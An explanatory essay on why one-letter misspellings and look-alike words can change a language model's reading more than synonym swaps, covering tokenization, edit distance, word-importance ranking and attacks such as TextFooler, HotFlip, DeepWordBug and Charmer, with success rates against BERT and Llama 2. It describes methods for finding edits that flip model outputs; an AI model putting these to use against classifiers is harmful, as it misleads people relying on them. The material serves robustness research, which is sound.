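# Why misspellings and look-alike words can change what a language model reads more than synonym swaps do

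## Words, tokens and kinds of edit

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, or a label for the text. Its output can change when a single letter of the input changes. Researchers study this weakness with perturbations, small edits to an input that let them compare the model's output before and after. One common perturbation is the synonym swap, which replaces a word with another of similar meaning. Another is the character-level edit, which inserts, deletes, replaces or transposes single characters, much as a hurried typist does. Here is one sentence with three different edits to the word "now":

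| Edit | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | The bridge is now open to lorries. |
| Synonym swap | The bridge is currently open to lorries. |
| Misspelling that makes no word | The bridge is niw open to lorries. |
| Misspelling that makes another word | The bridge is not open to lorries. |

Most readers will barely notice if "currently" replaces "now". They will stumble on "niw" but work out that it means "now". Changing "now" to "not" also alters only one letter, but readers will believe the opposite of what the original said, and nothing will look like a mistake. These edits may affect a language model quite differently because it receives text as tokens rather than letters.

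### From letters to vectors

Before a model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that picks out one row of the embedding table. That row holds the token's vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. The model's layers then work on the sequence of vectors. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "Tokenization" becomes two tokens, 30,642 and 1,634, while " is", with its leading space, is token 318 and " the" is token 262, a number that doesn't encode the letters t, h and e.

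A fixed list of whole words can't give every word its own token, because longer texts keep introducing new words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook chapter *Words and Tokens*, explain that the number of distinct words |V| in a body of text grows with its length N roughly as |V| = kN^β, where k and β are constants and β is often near one half. At one half, a text a hundred times longer has about ten times as many distinct words. Using pieces of words as tokens solves the problem, since they can be combined to form words that were not in the model's training text.

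Byte-pair encoding is a common method for choosing the pieces. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay in pieces.

A typing slip disrupts the merges that build a word's tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives "expkains" for "explains" as an example of keyboard noise, the replacement of a letter by its neighbour on the keyboard. The merges that assemble "explains" require l as the fourth letter. With a k there, every merge that would have used the l fails, and the tokenizer falls back on shorter pieces from its vocabulary. The model receives a different sequence of vectors, with nothing to mark it as a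 misspelling of a common word.

A typo can split a single-token word into odd pieces. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), typing "youneg" instead of "young" produces the tokens "you" and "neg". In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), adding a stray f to "development" produces "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". The model learned the vectors for these pieces from other contexts, and "elf" has little to do with development.

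The split also varies with the tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers, which they borrowed from existing models. Four of these tokenizers treat "doctor" and "doctro" as follows:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT (Google) | doctor | doc + tro |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | doctor | doct + ro |
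| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| Comma (trained on openly licensed text) | do + ctor | doc + tro |

This is usually called fragmentation, which means that the misspelled word has more tokens than the correct one, or rarer tokens. Zhu and colleagues link it to lower accuracy on reasoning tests. Counting tokens is not enough to detect a change, since both spellings in the Comma row have two tokens but share neither.

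Tokenizers can split correctly spelled words and keep misspelled ones whole. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "bury", which one tokenizer splits into "b" and "ury". Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer built on web pages full of the typo "teh" may well have a single token for it. Some models do not use word pieces at all. ByT5, a Google model, works on the bytes that encode the characters, so a one-letter typo changes a byte or so and leaves the rest of the sequence as it was.

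A synonym swap usually changes the model's input less. "Currently" is common enough to have its own token in most vocabularies, and it appears often in training text, in sentences much like those that contain "now". Words that occur in similar contexts tend to acquire similar vectors, so the swap replaces one familiar vector with another nearby. Designers of synonym-based tests rely on this, and often pick replacements from among a word's nearest vectors. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a known flaw in this method, which is that antonyms also occur in similar contexts. "Fast" lies near "slow", and "east" near "west". A correction called counter-fitting adjusts the vectors afterwards, pulling synonyms together and pushing merely related words apart. Using a thesaurus instead avoids the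 antonyms but often produces a word with the wrong sense. For example, it may offer "candid" for "open" in a sentence about a bridge that is open to lorries.

### Closeness in spelling and closeness in meaning

Edit distance measures how much two strings differ in spelling. The standard version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. The distance from "now" to "not" is 1, because only the w has to be replaced. The distance from "now" to "currently" is 8. Going from three letters to nine takes six insertions, and the o and the w must also be replaced because "currently" contains neither.

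Swapping two adjacent letters, as in "doctro", counts as two edits by this measure. A variant, Damerau-Levenshtein distance, counts the swap as one, which fits how people mistype.

"Not" is eight times closer to "now" in spelling than "currently" is, but "currently" is closer in meaning. "Colour" and "color" are close in both spelling and meaning, while "fast" and "slow" are far apart in spelling and opposite in meaning. Spelling and meaning do overlap somewhat, as in inflected forms such as "melt" and "melted", but limiting the number of changed letters does not limit how much the meaning can change.

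Short words are especially easy to misspell as other words, because so many words are spelled almost the same way. Changing or adding one letter turns "now" into "not", "new", "how", "low", "nor", "know" or "snow". Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* that even the longer non-word "acress" is a single edit away from six English words: actress, cress, caress, access, across and acres.

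Most misspellings people make are also single edits. Ingels (1996), in a thesis on correcting typed input, reviews a study of over 50,000 misspellings from scientific and scholarly databases. Only 7.5% contained more than one error. Dropped letters made up 34% of the total, extra letters 27%, wrong letters 19% and transpositions 12.5%. However, the study left out slips that produce another real word, which make up a good share of all slips.

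### Non-words, real words and look-alikes

A misspelling like "graffe" for "giraffe" is a non-word error, because no dictionary lists "graffe". A real-word error produces a different valid word, and may come from a typing slip ("there" for "three") or from confusion between words that sound alike ("piece" for "peace"). Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which between 25% and 40% of spelling errors were valid English words, such as "minuets" for "minutes".

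The distinction matters because a word list can detect only non-word errors. Ingels describes a user who asked a computer for the price of a Volvo 300 "from the rear 1988". Every word in the request is in the dictionary, so only the context shows that the user meant "year". A program that looks for real-word errors therefore has to treat every word in the text as a possible error.

Whether a misspelling counts as a real-word or a non-word error depends partly on the word list. "Wether", a castrated ram, is a valid word that most computer vocabularies omit, so typing it for "whether" is a real-word error by a large dictionary and a non-word error by a small one. The tokenizer's vocabulary is another separate list. Common real-word errors such as "not" for "now" usually cause no fragmentation, because one familiar token replaces another. The model then receives an ordinary sentence that the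 writer did not intend.

Look-alike words of this kind are easy to confuse with look-alike characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's scripts a number, often has several numbers for what looks like one letter. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) mention in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* that the Latin "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is number 1072. If the Cyrillic letter is put into an English word, a person will notice nothing, but the tokenizer receives a string that it may never have processed before. Cruder substitutes, such as letters with stray accents, take a little more effort to read. Eger and colleagues asked six people to restore sentences in which a program had replaced up to 80% of the characters with similar ones, and the six still recovered at least 93% of the characters on average.

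A look-alike character changes a word's encoding without changing the word, while a look-alike word is the wrong word with a normal encoding.

### What "changes the meaning" can mean

Suppose the task is to answer "Can lorries use the bridge?" from the sentence about the bridge. An edit to the sentence can change any of three things separately: what a human reader takes it to say (the reader's meaning), the answer that counts as right (the correct answer, or label), and how the model interprets the sentence, as shown by its output or internal states (the model's reading).

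Replacing "now" with "niw" doesn't change what the sentence means to a reader, so the correct answer is still yes, and the only uncertainty is whether the model reads it correctly. Replacing "now" with "not" reverses the meaning, so the correct answer becomes no. A model that changes its answer has then read the sentence correctly, and one that still answers yes has made an error. The correct answer also depends on the question. If the task is to name the sentence's topic, the answer is "transport" with either word, even though "not" reverses the meaning.

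Readers can also understand a sentence despite a real-word error if the context is strong enough. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is". Few people would hesitate to say seven, but six of the fourteen models got it wrong. They did so even though both words are single tokens, so the change didn't split the word into pieces.

Writers on the subject use "meaning" for three different things and rarely specify which. Zhu and colleagues define their edits as preserving the intended meaning, which is what a person still understands despite the typo. The semantic constraint in Roth and colleagues concerns whether the edited text still expresses the same content, and usually serves to justify keeping the old label. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the "weak" failures to a lack of "semantic stability" in the models' token representations, which is a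 claim about how the model reads the text. A typo could therefore change the meaning for the model but not for a human reader, while a synonym in the wrong sense may do the reverse.

### Adversarial examples and how researchers count them

An adversarial example is an edited input that the model gets wrong, although it got the original right and the correct answer has not changed. Let f(x) be the model's output on the original text x, x′ the edited text, and y the correct answer for both. Then x′ is an adversarial example if f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y.

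Most researchers add constraints on the edit. Eger and colleagues require that a human observer still understand the original meaning. Roth and colleagues list this as one possible constraint and avoiding suspicion as another. Their running example shows that the two can conflict. An attack changed "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help, and an English-to-German translation system rendered the temperature as 22°C. The edited sentence looks natural enough to avoid suspicion, but it fails a strict test of meaning because the number is different.

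An attack, in this literature, is a procedure that searches for such edits. Many attacks first give each word an importance score, an estimate of how much the word matters to the output, and edit the highest-scoring words first. The standard measure of how well an attack works is its success rate:

attack success rate = (inputs right before the edit and wrong after it) ÷ (inputs right before the edit)

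If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and an attack turns 200 of those 800 into errors, the rate is 25%. Some researchers, including Altıntaş and colleagues, report the relative drop in accuracy instead. That figure can be lower because edits occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the edits also corrected 40 of the 200 answers that were originally wrong, accuracy would fall from 80% to 64%, a relative drop of 20%.

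Both measures depend on correct labels. If an edit produces "The bridge is not open to lorries" but the label is still the old answer, "yes", a model's correct answer of "no" counts as a successful attack.

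## The argument that importance scores miss one-letter changes

An importance score measures how much a model's output depends on a word already in the text. Someone searching for harmful edits needs to know how much the output would change if another word replaced it. These two measures tend to agree when the replacement is a synonym, but they can differ greatly when it is a look-alike, because a look-alike may introduce a meaning that the original sentence did not contain.

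### Scoring a word by taking it away

Let F(x) be a model's confidence in the answer it first gave for the text x, as a probability between 0 and 1. F keeps referring to that first answer even if an edit makes the model prefer another. The deletion score of the i-th word is

I(i) = F(x) − F(x without word i)

A high score means that removing the word greatly lowers the model's confidence. A score near zero means that removing the word hardly changes its confidence, and a negative score means that confidence rises.

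*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextFooler, a widely used attack based on this score. If deleting a word changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new answer to the word's score. Suppose deleting a word cuts a model's confidence in "positive" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises its confidence in "negative" from 0.1 to 0.7. The word then scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. TextFooler sorts the words by score and works down the list, trying up to 50 near-synonyms for each word until the answer changes.

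Masking is similar to deletion, but it replaces the word with a token that stands for an unknown word, so the other words keep their positions. *TSCheater* (2024), an attack on models that process Tibetan text, scores each syllable or word by how much the model's confidence in the right label drops when it is masked.

Deletion and masking both cost one query, meaning one run of the model, for every word in the text. A third score needs access to the model's internals but covers all the words at once. It uses the loss L, a number that rises as the model's confidence in the answer falls. The gradient of L with respect to a word's vector gives the direction in which a small movement of that vector would raise the loss fastest, and how steep the rise would be. The score keeps only the steepness:

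G(i) = ‖∇L with respect to eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the vector of word i, and the double bars mean length. A word with several tokens has several gradients. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) averages the gradients, while *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) adds up their lengths, which gives higher scores to words split into more tokens.

None of these calculations involves a candidate replacement.

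### What the searcher wants to know

Write C(i) for the set of replacements that the searcher allows for word i, and x[i→c] for the text with c in place of word i. The most damaging replacement lowers the model's confidence by

V(i) = the largest value of F(x) − F(x[i→c]) over all c in C(i)

*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes most word-based attacks without access to a model's internals as having two stages. The first computes I for every word. The second searches for the best replacement, in effect computing V, starting with the highest-scoring words. If the attack succeeds early or stops after a fixed share of the words, it never computes V for the rest.

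Adding and subtracting the same term shows how I and V are related:

F(x) − F(x[i→c]) = I(i) + N(i, c), where N(i, c) = F(x without word i) − F(x[i→c])

The fall in confidence is the effect of removing the old word, I(i), plus the effect of putting the new word in the gap, N. Since I(i) is the same for every replacement of a given word, the fall in confidence varies between replacements only because N varies. Ranking words by I therefore works only to the extent that N can be predicted from I.

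A good synonym restores what deletion took away, so N is close to −I and the total is close to zero. A poorer synonym restores only part of it, so the total fall is between zero and I. If the model barely uses a word, I is small, so the fall is small with any synonym.

The gradient leads to the same conclusion. For a small move from the old word's vector to the new one's, the rise in loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the move, which cannot exceed G(i) × ‖e_c − eᵢ‖. If all the synonyms lie within a distance r of the old word, none can raise the loss by much more than r × G(i). *TextShield* (2023) derives a similar link between gradients and vulnerability for an attack that always steps to the nearest word vector. Its derivation treats the vectors as continuous, but a real attack has to jump from one word's vector to another's. The difference may not matter much for near neighbours.

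A non-word error acts roughly like deletion. If "now" becomes "niw" and the resulting pieces mean little to the model, N is close to zero and the fall is close to I. But if a misspelling appeared often in training, the model may treat it almost as the correct word, and N is then close to −I, as with a synonym. The pieces can also have associations of their own, like the "elf" in the misspelling of "development".

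When a misspelling produces another real word, the new word's effect has no particular connection to the original word's importance score. The deletion score for "now" comes from comparing the sentence with and without "now". Changing "now" to "not" adds a negation, which the score can't reflect because neither version contains "not".

Even for ordinary word swaps, I only weakly predicts success. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) examined word swaps that people devised to fool a classifier. The average deletion score of the words they replaced correlated with success at only r = 0.26, equivalent to about 7% of the variance. The paper points out that a human attacker has to find a suitable replacement as well as a word to remove.

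Replacing words with high importance scores sometimes barely changes a model's output, while replacing a single low-scoring word can reverse it. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), researchers replaced both the 10% of words that contributed most to an essay's grade and the 10% that contributed least with similar words. The grades from two automatic scoring models changed by only 4.8% and 2.4% on average. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, give the example "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". "Because" has a score of −0.1, the eighth highest of the ten words, compared with 14.1 for "movie" and 13.1 for "not". An attack that replaced the three highest-scoring words failed, but changing "because" to "as" turned the classifier's answer from negative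 to positive.

The "because" example is a problem for the simple version of the argument, since "as" is a synonym. A low score evidently doesn't guarantee that swapping in a synonym is harmless. But Ni and colleagues chose the sentence to illustrate the advantages of their own method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### A worked example

Suppose someone gives a model the sentence "The committee has now approved the drug" and asks whether the committee has approved the drug. The model answers yes. The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how I and V can differ.

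| Edit | Confidence in "yes" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | |
| Delete "now" | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| "now" → "already" | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| "now" → "niw" | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| "now" → "not" | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Delete "approved" | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| "approved" → "endorsed" | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| "approved" → "aproved" | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The deletion score of "approved" is 0.42 and that of "now" is 0.01, so a ranked attack tries "approved" first and reaches "now" late or never. Among the replacements in the table, however, the best one for "approved" produces a fall of 0.07, while changing "now" to "not" produces a fall of 0.93. Removing "now" accounts for 0.01 of that fall, and adding "not" accounts for the other 0.92.

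One established score, probability-weighted word saliency (PWWS), does take replacements into account. It multiplies a word's masking score by V, the fall from its best replacement. Whether this ranks "now" first depends on how the formula uses the masking score. Suppose that masking gives the same scores as deletion in the table. In the plain product that Yoo and colleagues describe, "approved" gets 0.42 × 0.07 = 0.029 and "now" gets 0.01 × 0.93 = 0.009, so "approved" still comes first. The formula in *TSCheater* first passes the masking scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to one. This flattens the differences, so the weight of "approved" is only about 1.5 times that of "now". The V of "now" is about 13 times that of "approved", so "now" comes first by a wide margin.

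PWWS must compute V for every word before it can rank any of them, so it loses much of the saving in queries that ranking is meant to provide. In 8 of the 15 experiments that Yoo and colleagues count, PWWS used more queries than a search without ranking.

### Why attackers rank words at all

If V is what matters, the obvious method is to try every replacement, but there can be too many combinations to test. Yoo and colleagues calculate that a text of W words with T possible replacements each has (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions. With TextFooler's limit of 50 synonyms per word, the seven words of the committee sentence allow about 897 billion.

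Attackers avoid most of these combinations by changing one word at a time. A greedy search tries every replacement of every word, keeps the best one, and repeats until the answer changes. The number of queries it needs grows with the square of the number of words, while a ranked search needs a number that grows in proportion to the word count. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT, a Google model, after training it to classify restaurant and business reviews. With dictionary synonyms, the greedy search needed 1,480 queries on average for each successful attack, and ranking by deletion score needed 238. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) add in *Explain2Attack* that an attacker who sends fewer queries is less likely to arouse suspicion.

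Single-character edits are easier to count. A text of n characters has n places that hold a character and n + 1 gaps before, between and after them, which makes 2n + 1 places in all. At each place the searcher can put any symbol of the alphabet or nothing. Putting a symbol in a gap is an insertion, putting nothing where a character stood is a deletion, and putting in a different character is a replacement. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, use this to show that the number of variants is at most

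(alphabet + 1)(2 × length + 1)

The committee sentence has 39 characters without a full stop. With 26 letters and a space as the alphabet, the limit is 28 × 79 = 2,212. Some of these edits produce the same sentence, such as deleting either m from "committee", and some leave the sentence unchanged. Ignoring capitals, 2,090 distinct edited sentences remain.

A program can check 2,090 sentences fairly easily. But the limit rises to 47,292 for the longest news item that Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention, which has 844 characters, and to about five million for two edits to the committee sentence. Ranking words by importance sharply reduces the number of sentences to check. Scoring the seven words of the committee sentence takes seven queries, and its top word, "approved", has at most 28 × 17 = 476 one-character variants.

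The case for ranking words by importance is weakest for a single edit to a short text. Such edits are worth studying because *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) reports that a large share of the adversarial examples produced by existing attacks change only one word. Someone looking only for real-word errors can shrink the search further by first checking each variant against a dictionary. Only about a hundred of the 2,090 variants replace the original with another ordinary English word, such as "had" for "has", "committed" for "committee" or "drag" for "drug". The model can process all of these, so there is no need to decide in advance which words matter.

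### Scoring the replacement with a gradient

For longer texts there is a cheaper way to take the replacement into account. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, devised it for models that read characters instead of tokens. Such a model can represent each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position in the row identifies the letter. The gradient of the loss then has an entry for every letter at every position, including the letters that are absent from the text. To estimate the effect of changing letter a to letter b at position j, HotFlip subtracts one entry from another:

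estimated rise in loss = ∂L/∂xⱼ(b) − ∂L/∂xⱼ(a)

In the committee sentence, the w in "now" is the 21st character. The estimated effect of changing "now" to "not" is the gradient's entry for t at that position minus its entry for w. One forward run of the model and one backward pass give the entries for all 1,014 single-letter replacements, while an exact search would need 1,014 runs. HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as a series of replacements because they shift the letters that follow in the word.

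In one of its examples, a classifier labeled a story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

The same idea works for whole tokens. The estimated rise in loss from replacing "now" with "not" is the gradient at "now" multiplied by the difference between the two words' vectors. The importance score G(i) uses the same gradient but ignores its direction. Suppose, in an invented example with two-number vectors, that the gradient at "now" is (0.2, 0.1), so G is about 0.22. If "already" differs from "now" by (0.1, −0.2), the estimated rise in loss is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. If "not" differs from "now" by (4, 3), the estimate is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. G is the same low score whichever word replaces "now", whereas HotFlip's estimate separates the harmless replacement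 from the harmful one.

This estimate solves only part of the problem because it assumes that the loss changes at the same rate all the way from one word to the other. That is reasonable for short moves but doubtful for long ones, which are the moves that matter here. When a model is very sure of its answer, the loss may be almost flat near the original text and climb steeply further out, in which case the estimate for "not" will be too low. A misspelling with more tokens than the correct word also has no single vector to compare with the old one. The method needs the model's gradients too, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't share. A sensible compromise is to use the estimates to shortlist edits and then run the model on each one.

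### Who has made the argument

No published work seems to set out the whole argument. Several earlier attacks choose the most important words or tokens first and then put typos into them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues come closest to stating the argument when they comment, in their review of earlier attacks, that judging the importance of characters from token-level information "can be sub-optimal". They do not discuss look-alike words or give an example.

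Their own attack, Charmer, which made the classifiers fail on the great majority of texts they had classified correctly, scores positions within the text instead of words. It puts a space at each of the 2n + 1 places, measures the change in loss, and shortlists the 20 places with the highest loss. It then tries the whole alphabet only at those places. In the committee sentence, replacing the w with a space gives "has no approved", which happens to contain a negative word and may therefore put the position on the shortlist. In general, though, the effect of a space predicts the effect of a particular letter no better than deletion predicts the effect of a particular word. For large language models, where each query takes a lot of computation, Charmer adds a step that masks every token to find the most important ones and searches only within those. This step could exclude a minor word such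 as "now".

Tuck and Verma provide some indirect evidence that importance rankings are less informative about character edits. They tried to detect edited texts by masking the highest-ranked words and measuring how far the model's internal representation of the text moved. With two attacks that replace whole words, detection was more accurate when the ranking was better at picking out the edited words (rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52 over 24 combinations of dataset, model and ranking method). With DeepWordBug, which edits characters, the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. On film reviews, masking random words detected DeepWordBug's edits with about 93% accuracy, nearly as well as the best ranking.

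However, this concerns detecting edits already made, not searching for new ones. DeepWordBug also chooses its targets by importance score, so hardly any of its edits would fall on the minor words the argument is about.

### The correct answer changes too

The main objection is that "not" reverses the sentence's meaning for every reader. The correct answer becomes no, as it did in the bridge example, so a model that switches to no is right. The edited sentence is therefore not an adversarial example, so an attack doesn't need to find it.

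Ebrahimi and colleagues note that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change a model's answer. Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) make the same point about character edits in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*. If a system's task is to identify gender, deleting one letter turns "she" into "he" and changes the answer a person would give.

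Many attacks therefore exclude such edits from the start. HotFlip accepts a character edit only if the result is missing from its vocabulary, which rules out real-word errors. To protect the grammar, Jin and colleagues remove stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", before TextFooler begins its replacements, but the standard lists they use also include "now". Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe constraints from two earlier studies of defences against typos. These forbid changing the first or last letter of a word and editing any word of fewer than four letters, so changing "now" to "not" would break both rules.

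The argument is considerably weaker if C(i) may contain only replacements that leave the correct answer unchanged. In the invented table, this rules out "not", so the best remaining replacement for "now" is "niw", with a fall of 0.03. The best replacement for "approved" still gives a fall of 0.07. The deletion score therefore ranks the two words correctly, with "approved" above "now", at least for someone looking for adversarial examples in the strict sense.

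Leaving such edits in can also make a classifier look right when it is wrong. In the example from Ni and colleagues, the failed attack produced "I do really like this photo because I dislike thrillers". The classifier still called this negative, which counted as a failure for the attack because the original label was negative. But the new sentence expresses a liking, so the classifier arguably failed. A model that still answers yes after "now" has become "not" makes the same kind of mistake, and a search for large falls in confidence will miss it because the model's confidence falls too little.

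### Where the argument still holds

The edited text, which the objection uses as the standard of correctness, is the wrong standard when somebody meant to write "now" and typed "not". The writer wanted readers to learn that the drug had been approved, but readers of a model's faithful summary will learn the opposite. Someone looking for the places where a slip would do the most harm should compare the model's output with the answer to the intended sentence. Every real-word error then belongs in C(i), and the deletion score will miss some of the worst.

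The likelihood of each slip also matters. If p(c) is the chance that a writer types c when aiming for word i, the average damage from slips on that word is the sum of p(c) × (F(x) − F(x[i→c])) over all the slips. Suppose that people type "aproved" once in 100 attempts and "not" for "now" once in 10,000. With the falls in the table, the average damage is 0.0007 for the first slip and about 0.0001 for the second, so misspelling the important word does more damage on average. But "aproved" never changes the model's answer in this example, while the slip to "not" would reverse it in about 100 of every million such sentences. Which slip is more dangerous depends on whether the harm comes from small losses of confidence or from reversed answers.

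The argument also holds when the context makes the intended word plain. Most readers of "The committee has not approved the drug, so pharmacies may sell it from Monday" will suspect that "not" should be "now", and will still say that the committee approved the drug. If a model answers no, it has made an error by the ordinary definition. Deleting "now" from the original sentence would not have revealed this risk, because the remaining words still support the answer yes. The argument also applies to tasks that don't depend on the negation, such as naming the topic, where any change of answer is a mistake.

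These cases may be less common than they seem. Context that shows a reader which word the writer meant is also available to the model, and can help it keep its original answer. The look-alikes that people correct most easily are often words that make no sense in the sentence, such as "mow" for "now", and these may be unlikely to lead a model to a particular wrong answer. The "number of days in a weak" example shows that context does not always prevent an error. But it is weaker evidence against ranking words by importance, because "week" is essential to that question and a deletion score would probably have put it near the top.

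## Attack experiments on ranking words by importance

If importance scores miss harmful one-letter edits, an attack that searches letter by letter should succeed on texts where an attack that ranks words first fails. In an ideal test, the two attacks would have the same permitted edits and number of queries, and differ only in how they choose where to edit. Most published comparisons vary several of these factors at once.

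### Early attacks, with and without ranking

DeepWordBug (2018) scores the words in a text and puts a random typo into each of the highest-scoring ones. TextBugger (2019) also starts with the top words, but it tries several typos for each and keeps the most damaging. It can also swap whole words. TextFooler ranks words in the same way, then replaces them with synonyms. Ranking is still common. For example, the word-swap attack in *destroR* (2025), a study of models for Bangla, ranks words by importance before substituting them.

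Ranking words by importance worked well against many classifiers of the time. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, note that a model with a whole-word vocabulary turns most misspellings into the same "unknown word" token. Misspelling a word then does about as much damage as masking it, so a masking score predicts the damage well. TextBugger also exploits this effect against newer models. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran it on BERT, 29% of the edited film reviews contained an unknown-word token, as did half of the edited texts in a question-answering test.

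A model that reads characters or word pieces receives a different input for almost every typo. Pruthi and colleagues found such models more vulnerable than whole-word models and attributed this to the attacker's wider choice of inputs. If so, the damage depends on both which word the attacker changes and which typo they use.

The attack in "Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition" has no ranking step. It tries every permitted edit (swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard) until the model's answer changes. If no single edit works, it keeps the one that lowered the model's confidence most and tries again on the remaining words. One edit per review cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%.

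However, the attack follows the earlier rules against changing short words or the first and last letters of any word, and it also leaves stop words unchanged.

### How Charmer searches

Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, has no such rules in its standard form. It tests every place in the text by putting a space there, or by deleting the space if there already is one. It then tries the whole alphabet at the 20 places with the highest loss. The loss is the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer minus the score of the right one, so the model makes an error once the loss rises above zero. Charmer keeps the edited text with the highest loss. If the model still gets that text right, Charmer searches again from that text, making up to ten edits in total (20 for news items, which are longer).

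For the committee sentence, Charmer needs 79 queries to test the places and at most 20 × 28 = 560 to try the characters. The total is at most 639, compared with up to 2,212 for an exhaustive search. The reduction is larger for longer texts. The film reviews in the tests have about 214 places on average and an alphabet of 55 characters, so an exhaustive search for one edit would need up to 12,000 queries, while Charmer needs about 1,330.

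Charmer also ranks positions in the text, but it scores each one by the effect of an actual edit there. It ranks them again after each edit, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words only once.

### Success rates on BERT and Llama 2

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer and competing attacks on five datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative, and AG-News contains news items, which the model sorts into four topics. The other three datasets contain pairs of texts. In MNLI and RTE, the model decides whether the second text follows from the first, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence answers a question. The attacks edit only the second text in each pair.

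The table gives success rates on BERT, with the average edit distance in brackets. "All permitted edits" is the attack by Pruthi and colleagues.

| Attack | What it ranks | SST-2 | AG-News | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | words | 81.39% (3.74) | 60.51% (11.75) | 84.88% (2.30) | 71.57% (4.52) | 65.67% (1.64) |
| TextBugger | words | 68.49% (5.97) | 50.85% (19.79) | 85.36% (4.17) | 75.77% (8.16) | 74.13% (3.38) |
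| TextFooler | words | 95.16% (17.17) | 78.98% (53.18) | 92.26% (9.83) | 80.64% (23.42) | 79.60% (7.42) |
| All permitted edits | nothing | 90.94% (2.22) | 90.02% (6.25) | 57.62% (1.32) | 17.70% (1.57) | 62.19% (1.18) |
| Charmer | places | 100.00% (1.47) | 98.51% (3.68) | 100.00% (1.14) | 97.68% (1.94) | 97.01% (1.55) |

TextFooler's edit distances are high because synonyms are rarely spelled similarly. The averages seem to leave out failed attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy texts can have a low average edit distance.

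On every dataset, Charmer beats all three attacks that rank words, but it differs from them in more than ranking. DeepWordBug inserts a random typo, while Charmer keeps the most damaging of about a thousand candidates. TextFooler has to find a near-synonym. Charmer may also insert digits, capitals and punctuation, and its most common edits insert punctuation marks, which are unusual typos.

The results for "all permitted edits" show how much these other differences matter. That attack doesn't rank words. It does far worse than DeepWordBug on MNLI and QNLI but better on SST-2 and AG-News. If ranking were the main handicap, it should have done better on all five datasets. Its rules about which letters it may change plausibly explain the weak results, because the second texts in MNLI are often short and contain few longer words.

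Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied such rules to Charmer, making it leave short words and first and last letters unchanged, use only lower-case letters and never edit the same word twice. Its success on SST-2 fell from 100% to 96.65%, and its average number of edits rose from 1.47 to 1.86. The rules account for roughly a third of the gap between Charmer and "all permitted edits" on that dataset. They may weaken the attack more on MNLI, where the comparison is missing.

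The researchers also attacked Llama 2-Chat, a chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters, by asking it the same questions in words. Each query to a model of this size takes a lot of computation, so they used a faster version of Charmer that keeps only the best place in each round.

| Attack | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 50.82% (5.24) | 49.93% (3.86) | 50.97% (2.67) |
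| TextBugger | 41.89% (8.99) | 58.92% (10.59) | 79.61% (7.76) |
| TextFooler | 85.79% (20.91) | 64.04% (18.03) | 86.41% (8.92) |
| Charmer, fast version | 95.47% (2.55) | 93.51% (2.40) | 97.10% (1.68) |

Two entries, DeepWordBug's results on RTE and TextFooler's on QNLI, are doubtful because identical numbers appear in the paper's results for another model, Vicuna, in TextFooler's case under a different dataset. At least one copy of each is probably a mistake. Charmer's lead is large enough to hold even if both entries are wrong, but the same differences between the attacks limit what we can conclude from it about ranking.

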